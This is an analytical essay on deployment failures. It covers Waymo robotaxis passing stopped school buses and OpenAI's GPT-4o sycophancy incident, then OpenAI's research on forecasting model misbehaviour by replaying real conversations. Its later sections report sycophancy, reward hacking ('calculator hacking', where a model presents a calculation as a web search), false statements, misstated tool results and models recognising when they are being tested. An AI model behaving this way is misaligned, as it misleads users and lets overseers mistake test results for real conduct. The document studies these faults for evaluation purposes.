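When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. In the 2025–26 school year, Waymo cars in Austin and Atlanta repeatedly drove past buses showing these signals. Waymo changed its software in November 2025, but the cars kept passing stopped buses.

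### From the Atlanta incident to the recall

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and down the road past the extended stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, describes the incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). It opened an inquiry on 17 October after seeing a media report. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought there had probably been similar incidents before.

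The news from Atlanta prompted the Austin Independent School District to review its own bus footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the district found Waymo cars had passed stopped school buses 19 times between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November. In one case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Atlanta's public schools recorded six more violations.

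In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo on 20 November, Austin ISD's lawyers cited a total of 19 violations. They demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo declined, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Four days after the lawyers' letter, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether it would stop driving at those times, had a software fix, or planned a recall.

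In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in the number of its cars passing stopped school buses. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to send out a software fix before the next scheduled release, and all the affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December, Waymo filed recall 25E084, which covered 3,067 vehicles. The recall changed nothing in the cars because they already had the new software.

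Waymo's software update and its recall refer to the same software, but some critics have counted them as two repairs. Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of automated vehicles for about 30 years, argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo failed twice to fix the fault, first with the update and then with the recall. The district also complained that Waymo cars passed stopped school buses five times after Waymo sent a letter on 5 November. These incidents are weak evidence that the repair failed, because the update was still reaching cars until 17 November and some of the cars involved may not have had it yet.

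### Why the cars drove on

Waymo explains the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form that a manufacturer completes for a recall. Its cars are designed to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. This feature was not new, but on 20 August 2025 Waymo released software that used a different method to predict what other road users were about to do. Most of the fleet received it in mid-September. The old feature and the new method then combined to produce the failure:

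1. The car slowed or stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. Using the new predictions, the software calculated that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The software gave moving out of the way priority over staying still.
4. The car drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its stop arm.

The robotaxis had no reason to make way, because a school bus doesn't leave until the driver has closed the door and turned off the signals. The November update changed the third step so that staying still for a school bus with active signals took priority. This is a sensible repair, since it should work even when the software wrongly predicts that the bus is about to move. But it can help only if the software recognises that the signals are on.

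Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had recorded 19 passings by then, so at least seven were not among the 12. The fault may also have caused some of those seven without leading to a citation that Waymo linked to it. This is less likely for the earliest ones, because FOX 7 Austin reported that the passings began in the first week of classes, about a month before the first event that Waymo attributes to the fault.

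That first attributed event took place on 22 September, the same day as the Atlanta incident, but they may be different events. Waymo says its car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then continued, and that its own monitoring found the event. The Atlanta car stopped, and NHTSA learned about that incident from the media.

The explanation in the recall report also doesn't fit the cars that never slowed down. Koopman writes that in many of the videos the car doesn't visibly stop or slow, and FOX 7 Austin describes several cars that kept accelerating past buses while students got on or off. Waymo offers its explanation for only 12 citations, so it is more likely incomplete than wrong, though Koopman concludes that it is wrong. A car that drives straight past may not have recognised the bus's signals, but no official document has confirmed this.

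### The remote agent who answered "No"

On 1 December, two weeks after every car had the update, a Waymo car in Austin passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. In mid-December the district and Waymo brought seven buses and two Waymo cars to a car park for about four hours to collect data, School Transportation News reports. Waymo said the session covered different light patterns and conditions. The data could help the software recognise a bus's signals, but the session could not test how the car behaves when other traffic is waiting behind it or when a person gives it the wrong information.

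The best-documented failure after the update is of the second kind. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

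Waymo's software can request information or advice from people at a remote site. While the car waited, the software sent an agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. No one was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car.

The car slowed, stopped and then went on, so from the outside this failure looked like the ones that led to the recall. The update made a car stay still for a school bus with active signals, but the agent had just told the software that this bus had none. So the update probably could not have prevented this passing, even if it worked perfectly. A better answer from the agent, or a rule against relying on one answer, might have prevented it.

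The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and it isn't clear why the agent gave that answer. People were also supposed to catch the software's mistakes at Kenwood High School, where someone acted on an alert that others had already cancelled. A person added to a system can correct its mistakes but can also introduce new ones. The car was already in the safest place, so a wrong "Yes" would only have made it wait a little longer, whereas the wrong "No" sent it past children. By the same reasoning as for the refused eye photographs, the car should wait unless the chance that the signals are on is extremely small. Waymo could, for example, require a second agent to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, although this would hold up traffic more often.

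The known passings therefore have at least two causes, and probably three:

| What the car did | Cause | Would the November update prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Slowed or stopped, then moved out of the way | New predictions combined with an older feature | Yes, if it works as Waymo describes |
| Stopped, then went on after a remote agent's answer | The agent wrongly reported no active signals | Probably not |
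| Drove past without visibly slowing | Unknown, possibly a failure to recognise the signals | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because Waymo says the update also contained other improvements around school buses, without describing them.

### How much the repair achieved

School Transportation News reports that Austin's school district had counted 24 passings by mid-January, five more than by mid-November. Education Week (2026) puts the count at 23. In the autumn, the district had recorded 19 in about 12.6 weeks, or 1.5 per week. There were about 5.3 weeks of school between 17 November and 14 January, allowing three weeks for holidays.

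If the update had no effect, Austin should have seen about eight passings in that time. If it prevented every failure of the kind Waymo described, and if all 12 linked citations came from Austin, other causes should still have produced about three. Austin recorded five. Assuming that passings occur independently, the chance of seeing five or fewer is 19% when eight are expected, and the chance of seeing five or more is 18% when three are expected. Passings continued after the update, but Austin's count fits an update that completely removed one cause about as well as it fits one that had no effect.

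On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first inquiry and opened recall query RQ26006. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA will examine whether the software fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes NHTSA's filing, which says "a majority" of the incidents the agency had identified happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA keeps the totals confidential, and opening a query does not mean it has found that the fix failed.

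Even so, the statement suggests many more passings than the public knows about. If NHTSA included all 19 of Austin's autumn passings, at least 20 others must have happened after the repair, and Austin had publicly reported only about five of those by mid-January. The rest may have happened later or in other cities. Some may also be less serious, because NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo about every alleged passing, including those of buses that were only starting to extend the stop arm. However, Bot Mutiny notes that NHTSA's summary lists just eight citations from the Austin district, so the count may not include all 19.

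The cars may have become less likely to pass a stopped school bus even though most of the incidents came after the repair, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. If, for example, 40% of the incidents happened in the three school months before the repair and 60% in the nine school months after it, the monthly rate would have halved. If Waymo also had more cars on the road by then, the rate per car would have fallen by more than half.

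Waymo says that it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March 2026, which implies that its cars were still getting them until about then. If the incidents also stopped in March, the 60% in the example would all have happened in about four school months, or 15% per month compared with 13% before the repair. The November update would then have had very little effect, and some later change would have stopped the incidents. Citations are a poor measure of incidents, though, because a car can pass a bus that has no camera. NHTSA has the dates, so it should be able to tell whether the November update or a later change worked.

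### A new setting or new software

The recall report is evidence that a software change caused these failures. Under ordinary distribution shift, the cars would have failed because they had learned to drive in general traffic and were not prepared for school buses. But Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, and the company traces the fault to software released that August. The cars met the same kind of bus on the same streets as before, but the new software responded differently. In the terms used earlier, $f$ changed while $Q$ stayed the same.

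The school calendar may help explain why Waymo didn't catch the fault before release. Waymo released the software one day after classes began in Austin. Few school buses run during the summer holidays, so test drives in those months would have included few stopped buses with their signals on. Waymo doesn't describe its tests of the August release in the recall report, and it may have used simulations or older recordings with plenty of buses. If it relied mainly on recent driving, its tests would have included almost no situations in which the new fault could appear.

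The calendar also makes it harder to interpret the number of reports. Let $N$ be the number of times Waymo cars meet a stopped school bus, $p$ the chance that a car passes it illegally, and $d$ the chance that someone detects and reports the passing. The expected number of reports is

$$N \times p \times d.$$

In autumn 2025 all three probably increased. Schools reopened, which raised $N$. The August release raised $p$. After the Atlanta incident, journalists and school officials started looking for more passings, which raised $d$. A tenfold rise in reports could come from a tenfold rise in any one of them, or from each slightly more than doubling.

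Austin's cameras solve part of this problem. They had been recording since the first day of school, so officials could search the old footage for passings that happened before anyone was looking for them. The cameras can't provide $N$, because a school district has no reason to count the cars that stop. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. With that number and the dates of the incidents, the agency could compare $p$ before and after both the August release and the November update.

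In a city whose buses have no cameras, $d$ may be close to zero, and an absence of reports is weak evidence of how the cars behave there. For this reason, Koopman thinks the recorded passings are only a small part of the total. He also argues that Waymo acted only once it came under public pressure. The recall report gives the company some support, because Waymo's own monitoring picked up the event of 22 September and its engineers noticed a rise in passings in October, though it is unclear from the report whether they noticed before or after NHTSA opened its inquiry on 17 October. The footage from Austin gave the public and the regulator a record that did not depend on Waymo. Without it, there would have been little outside evidence that the passings continued after the repair.

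### Flooded roads and construction zones

Waymo filed two more recalls in 2026 for cars that kept driving when they should have stopped. On 20 April an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and kept going. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* places the incident in San Antonio, Texas. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

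The flooding problem resembles the school bus failures because in both cases a car responded to a hazard and then continued, but the documents do not support a shared cause. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers software going back to March 2022, more than three years before the release that Waymo blames for the school bus fault. It also covers a newer generation of the driving system. Waymo gives no cause for the flooding problem and does not mention making way for other vehicles. It was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the report.

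The other recall is more like the school bus case. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. The school bus fault also involved giving the wrong goal priority, and may have involved a recognition problem too, but Waymo doesn't trace the two faults to the same piece of software.

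The construction failures may be another case in which a repair removed one cause and left others. On six occasions in April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned about and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Better information about closed ramps would not necessarily help a car that is already on the freeway and swerving away from something else. Waymo restricted freeway driving again until it could identify the root causes, and began updating the software in June. It also gave its remote agents more ways to help a car that enters a construction zone, which will be useful only if the agents recognise the situation correctly.

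Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* reports that California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 because its cars had entered closed sections. The article doesn't make clear whether this happened before or after the June update, so it is not yet good evidence that this repair also failed.

### Waymo's safety record and the school bus problem

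Waymo mainly defends itself by citing its overall safety record. When it announced the school bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. By spring 2026 the company's figure was 13 times, based on 170 million miles of driving. Waymo also said the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, and that none of the illegal passes linked to the fault had led to a collision.

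Human drivers set a low standard here. An Austin school official said the district had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles that passed its buses. The Waymo car on East Oltorf Street did stop before it received the wrong answer.

An average over all driving can nevertheless hide a serious problem in one situation. Suppose that Waymo's cars are 12 times safer than human drivers everywhere except near stopped school buses, where they are 10 times more dangerous, and that such buses account for 0.1% of the risk human drivers pose to pedestrians. Taking the human rate as 1, Waymo's overall rate would be

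$$0.999 \times \tfrac{1}{12} + 0.001 \times 10 \approx 0.093,$$

which is still almost 11 times better than human drivers. The overall figure would barely reveal the problem. It is also partly out of date, because Waymo's cars drove their first 100 million miles before the August release and so could not have encountered the fault. (Even for a fixed version of the software, it takes a very large number of miles to show that rare crashes are rarer than with human drivers.)

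The absence of collisions is reassuring, but it is limited evidence of safety. If none of Austin's 24 passings led to a collision, the risk per passing could still be as high as about 12%, by the same calculation as for the Ariane 4 flights. The true risk is probably far lower, since Waymo's cars can still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. But they cannot avoid every child who runs into the road. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA is investigating the incident separately.

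Koopman estimates that Waymo's roughly 200 cars in Austin had 12 school bus violations per 100 cars, compared with about one per 100 for human drivers. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because a taxi spends far more time on the road than a private car. NHTSA's figures of two million miles a week and about 2,000 vehicles come to about 1,000 miles per vehicle each week, several times what most private cars drive. The extra driving could explain part of the twelvefold difference, but probably not all of it unless the taxis also meet more school buses per mile. The right comparison is the share of encounters with stopped buses that end in a violation, which again requires the number that NHTSA asked for.

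His argument about repetition is stronger. The same school official said that about 98% of the people who got a violation did not get a second one that semester. Those drivers each learn separately, but Waymo's cars run shared software, so a fault is in every car until Waymo corrects it, and a single correction can improve them all. Because Waymo can update its whole fleet in two weeks, repeatedly passing stopped school buses is harder to excuse for the company than for thousands of different people.

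Koopman thinks a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful, competent driver in each situation, however safe it is on average. This standard could keep a car off the road even if the car would prevent many injuries overall. Koopman answers that Waymo could keep its cars away from school buses and continue driving everywhere else. The company did something similar with floods and construction zones, restricting driving while it worked on a fix.

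Stopping the service during the hours Austin asked for would have taken Waymo's cars off the road for more than eight hours every school day, and passengers who switched to human drivers might have faced a higher risk of a crash if Waymo's figures are right. But Waymo had less disruptive options. Koopman points out that districts publish their bus stops and approximate times, so Waymo could have routed its cars around streets with stops at those times, or put safety drivers in the cars that had to use them. The passings continued after the first repair, so there was a strong case for taking these measures until Waymo had identified the remaining causes.

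## ChatGPT: faults the release tests missed, and forecasts from past conversations

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. This fault was harder to count than the one in the Austin footage, where anyone watching could tell whether a car had passed a stopped bus.

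According to OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see from early use that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

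### What the tests of GPT-4o had shown

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to rate each reply. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Waymo's school bus fault also came from combining a new component with an older one.

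Three kinds of check bore on how the new model would treat ordinary users:

| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of questions | Generally good |
| User trial | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some said it felt slightly off |

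The company also ran safety tests, but the ones that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, but the company's research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, was not yet part of the release process. The expert testers did not name sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

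OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and its testers' vague unease. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The software developer Simon Willison thinks the biggest mistake was giving the automated tests and user trials more weight than the testers' judgment. He is probably right about this release, but OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had disliked a model that turned out to be fine. If that happened often, blocking every such release would hold back many good models. It would have been less disruptive to ask the testers what felt wrong and write a test for it.

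### A trial with the right users and the wrong measure

The leaf classifiers failed because their test photographs did not resemble the ones farmers take. The trial of GPT-4o avoided this problem because it used real users' ordinary messages, so its cases came from $Q$, the distribution in use. The fault was in the loss $\ell$, which counted a reply as good if the user liked it.

Suppose that in 1% of conversations the user needs to hear that a plan is a bad idea. The old model says so, and 60% of those users give it a thumbs-up. The new model praises the plan, and 90% give it a thumbs-up. In all other conversations, approval rises from 80% to 82%. Overall approval then rises from 79.8% to 82.1%. A larger trial would only measure that rise more precisely. Dividing the conversations into groups would not reveal the problem, as it would with the dim photographs, because here approval rises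 most where the advice is worst.

The trial also relied on the same kind of user rating that OpenAI had just added to the training. If users tend to reward agreement, training on their ratings makes the model more agreeable, and the model then scores higher in a trial that uses those ratings. Both the training and the trial assumed that higher ratings meant a better model. That shared assumption is a common cause of failure, like the identical software in Ariane 5's two guidance units.

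OpenAI's Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI did not test for it. The Ariane 5 partners, by contrast, had left the trajectory out of their specification. Fortune (2025) quotes a critic who found it concerning that OpenAI had released a model with goals so different from the ones it wanted.

The gap became more serious because, according to OpenAI, people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much a year earlier. Flattery does more harm in a conversation about leaving a marriage than in one about a spreadsheet. In its first account, OpenAI also says it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

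Restoring the old version removed the update's fault. To prevent another, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials look good. Its *GPT-5 System Card* claims significant advances in minimising sycophancy. The *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that a later update, made with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, reduced poor responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. OpenAI also created new test sets for that update, including one for emotional reliance. These are the company's own measurements, but they cover the kind of harm that the release tests missed in April.

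### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A new test for each known fault does not help with faults that nobody has thought of. In 2026 OpenAI's researchers described a method meant to find some of these before release, and to forecast how common the known ones will be. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call it deployment simulation. It has five steps:

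1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, $Y$. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model, $X$, write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit that searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix the grading instructions for each, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
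5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with $X$ and compare the rates.

The method predicts $r_c(X)$, the rate of fault $c$ after model $X$ is released, from $r_c(X\to Y)$, the rate of the same fault when $X$ answers messages originally sent to model $Y$.

This setup resembles the silent trial of the sepsis alarm, except that a chat user's next message depends on the reply they see. Because the user never sees the candidate model's reply, the simulation stops after one reply. Williams and colleagues simulated longer exchanges in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

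The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to those. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, with GPT-5 as the grader. Eleven involved harmful content or harmful effects on users, and nine involved deception or similar faults.

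### Forecasting whether a fault will become more common

OpenAI's older method, called Challenging Prompts, tests each model on messages that made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine kinds of harmful content, so the three changes of model give 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the older method in 7 (54%).

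Extremist content explains part of the gap. No model produced any in the older test, so that test predicted no change, and Williams and colleagues counted that prediction as wrong in all three comparisons. Without those three, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 comparisons and the older method in 7. In the 14 comparisons with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the older method 9 times, about as often as guessing would be. Small changes matter less to a decision about release, so this weakness is tolerable.

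### The comparison with last time's rate

A developer can also forecast without a test, by assuming that each fault will be as common as it was with the previous model. Williams and colleagues expected the simulation to be more accurate than this assumption for GPT-5.4, but it was not. The table gives the rates per 100,000 replies for five of the 20 faults.

| Fault | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
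|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as true what its own reasoning indicates is false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the method's best result. The fault became three times as common, and the forecast was within 5% of the actual rate. A forecast that assumed the previous rate would have missed the increase. The fourth row is discouraging after what happened with GPT-4o. Emotional reliance more than doubled, and the simulation did not predict this even though OpenAI was now measuring it.

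To compare the forecasts fairly, the researchers chose a score in advance. If a fault occurs in $K$ of $N$ replies and the forecast rate was $p$, the score is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K\log p+(N-K)\log(1-p)\right].$$

A lower score means the forecast treated the actual count as more probable. The simulation scored better than last time's rate on 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it would be better).

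Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation forecast better than the previous rate on 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on only 3 of the other 9. This split favors the simulation, because the previous rate is bound to be wrong for faults that changed a lot. The simulation would look less good to a developer deciding on a release, who can't yet know which faults those will be.

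They also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, across three releases. Much of this correlation arises because some faults are a hundred times as common as others under every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation with actual rates of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for last time's rates. Both have a median error of a factor of about 1.5.

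The researchers registered only the first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release, on 6 March 2026. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the outcomes. The first set did not clearly beat last time's rate (p = 0.64) or the older method (p = 0.13). After seeing the outcomes, they found they had entered one of the previous rates as 74 instead of 267.7. They reported the error, though correcting it weakened their case. OpenAI's public summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports the advantage on faults that changed a lot but omits the null result across all 20 faults.

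The simulation is therefore more useful as a warning that something may change than as a replacement for the previous rate. A developer can start from the previous rate and investigate when the simulation differs sharply from it.

### Calculator hacking

The last row of the table has the largest error. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser tool to do a calculation, then behaves as though it had searched the web. The user may think the answer has a source when it has none. Williams and colleagues classify this as reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in training without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage.

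The fault first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new misalignment the researchers knew of in these releases. They later ran their audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and concluded that it would have found the fault in time. This is promising because the replayed conversations came from users of GPT-5, which did not have the fault. Old messages can evidently reveal new behaviour if that behaviour comes from the model. But the researchers already knew what the audit should find, and finding one fairly common fault is weak evidence that the audit would find rarer ones.

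The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would produce 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, down from the previous 11.0. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Anyone relying on the forecast would have expected a large improvement, but the rate roughly tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its present form.

### Changed conversations or an unfaithful test

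A forecast can be wrong because people send the new model different messages, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. To separate the two, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own later conversations. For any fault, the total error is then the product of two factors:

$$\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.2)}=\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4\to5.2)}.$$

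The first factor compares real replies with simulated ones in the same set of conversations, so it measures the error caused by the unfaithful test environment. The second keeps the environment the same and changes the conversations. With a perfect environment, the largest error for any fault would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator hacking error (21/2.5 is about 8).

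No one has published a specific cause. Williams and colleagues suspect that most such errors arose because the software they used to generate replies differed from the software that serves ChatGPT users. They say they have since corrected this, but their paper includes no ChatGPT forecast that confirms the repair. The browser tool may also have behaved differently in the simulation. Ariane 5's engineers had a similar problem when they simulated whole flights with software models in place of the real guidance units. OpenAI can reasonably call the result good news, because engineers can repair a test environment more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

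Comparing one simulation with another can remove some of this error. For harassment, the simulated rate for GPT-5.2 was 37.6 per 100,000 and the real rate 56.0. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was similarly low, at 36.5 against a real 63.4. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by the simulated change gives

$$56.0\times\frac{36.5}{37.6}\approx54.4,$$

which is much closer. Across the nine kinds of content with published figures, however, this correction would have improved five forecasts and worsened four.

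The environment is harder to reproduce when a model edits files or sends requests over a network, because the files and websites change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services. They then asked a third model to pick the real continuation from a pair, one real and one simulated. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% before the imitator had these resources. This is impressive, but a continuation that another model can't distinguish from a real one may still differ in ways that affect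 whether a rare fault appears.

### How users' prompts change

Changes in the conversations caused less of the error partly because the forecasts looked only a few months ahead, but use changed even in that time. For a typical fault, the rate varied more during one model's release than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to system prompts may explain some of this. The researchers concluded that they should probably have sampled only the most recent conversations.

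Independent work suggests that a change in users can matter more than the passage of time. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to OpenAI's models. The messages date from April 2023 to May 2024. On a scale where lower values mean a larger difference, messages from different periods scored 0.54 on average and messages from different places 0.05.

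They then trained small language models on messages from one period, place or group of users and tested them on messages from another. GPT-4o judged whether their replies were better than those of a model of the same type trained on messages from the same period, place or group as the test. The models trained on a different period, place or group lost 73% of these comparisons on average, and 88% when the user group had changed. Two equally good models would each lose half the time if there were no ties, so a 73% loss rate does not mean that accuracy fell by 73%. For example, a model trained on the first few months lost 53% of comparisons on messages from month 7 and tied 15%.

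The experiment is good evidence that training messages from the right users help a small, specialised model, but weaker evidence about ChatGPT, whose training is far broader. Some of the effect may come from the training replies, because several OpenAI models wrote them. Still, a forecast based on ChatGPT's existing users could be poor for a new country or for the business customers Williams and colleagues excluded.

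Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, help explain why last time's rate was so hard to beat. They tested 19 open models on 12 collections of dated material, such as patents, medical articles and questions about the news. Predicting a model's next yearly score from its latest one gave an average error about a third smaller than predicting it from the mean of all earlier years. With monthly scores, methods that also used the trend did even better. Whether scores rose or fell on newer material depended on the task. Two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse on newer scientific citations but better on newer news questions. None of the material came from users' messages, so the results only indirectly support using recent chat data.

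### When a model can tell that it is in a test

Replaying real conversations also helps with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate $m_1$ when it recognises a test and $m_0$ when it does not, and that it recognises a share $t$ of the test runs. The test then measures

$$t\,m_1+(1-t)\,m_0.$$

If the model recognises every run as a test, the test measures only $m_1$, however many runs there are. A model with $m_1=0.1\%$ and $m_0=2\%$ would look twenty times safer in the test than it is for users. Like Ariane 4's record, the test would not cover the condition that matters.

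Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 reply in real conversations, simulated conversations and traditional tests. A separate run of GPT-5.2 then classified each transcript as real use or a test. It labelled 98.9–100% of the traditional test runs as tests, depending on the type of test, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones. The traditional tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations mistaken for tests involved people informally testing ChatGPT or asking for help with schoolwork.

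These percentages measure whether a model can identify a test when asked, so they are probably higher than $t$. The researchers also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before answering, and found explicit mentions of an alignment test in 26.8% of runs designed to reveal deception or sabotage, compared with 0.018% of production conversations. The June edition of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, shows that most of that 26.8% comes from one test about sabotaging safety evaluations, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 runs and had a rate of 43.68%. Of the other 14 tests, 13 had rates of 4% or less. Awareness is therefore a much bigger problem for some tests than for others, although a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

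There is some evidence that awareness affects results. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) states that it has already influenced tests of alignment. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* cites a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, said it could not properly evaluate the model's alignment, partly because the model's awareness was so strong.

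The simulated conversations are an improvement here, but GPT-5.2 had written the earlier replies in the conversations it was continuing. In a forecast, a different model wrote those replies, and a capable candidate model might notice the change in style.

### Faults the simulation can still miss

The release tests for GPT-4o used an inadequate measure, and deployment simulation could have the same problem. The same graders produce the forecast and check it later. If they overlook a kind of flattery, they will find little of it before or after release, and the forecast will look accurate. None of the 20 categories covers ordinary flattery, although two cover emotional reliance and the reinforcement of delusions. The open-ended audit might have caught GPT-4o's behaviour, but only if it counted excessive agreement as a fault. To detect some kinds of deception, the graders also need the model's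 written reasoning, which may become less informative in future models.

OpenAI says its experiments cannot be expected to measure anything that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations, but it would happen about 50 times a week if 500 million people each had one conversation a week. Testers can look for such faults by choosing messages likely to cause them, so the older kind of test is still necessary.

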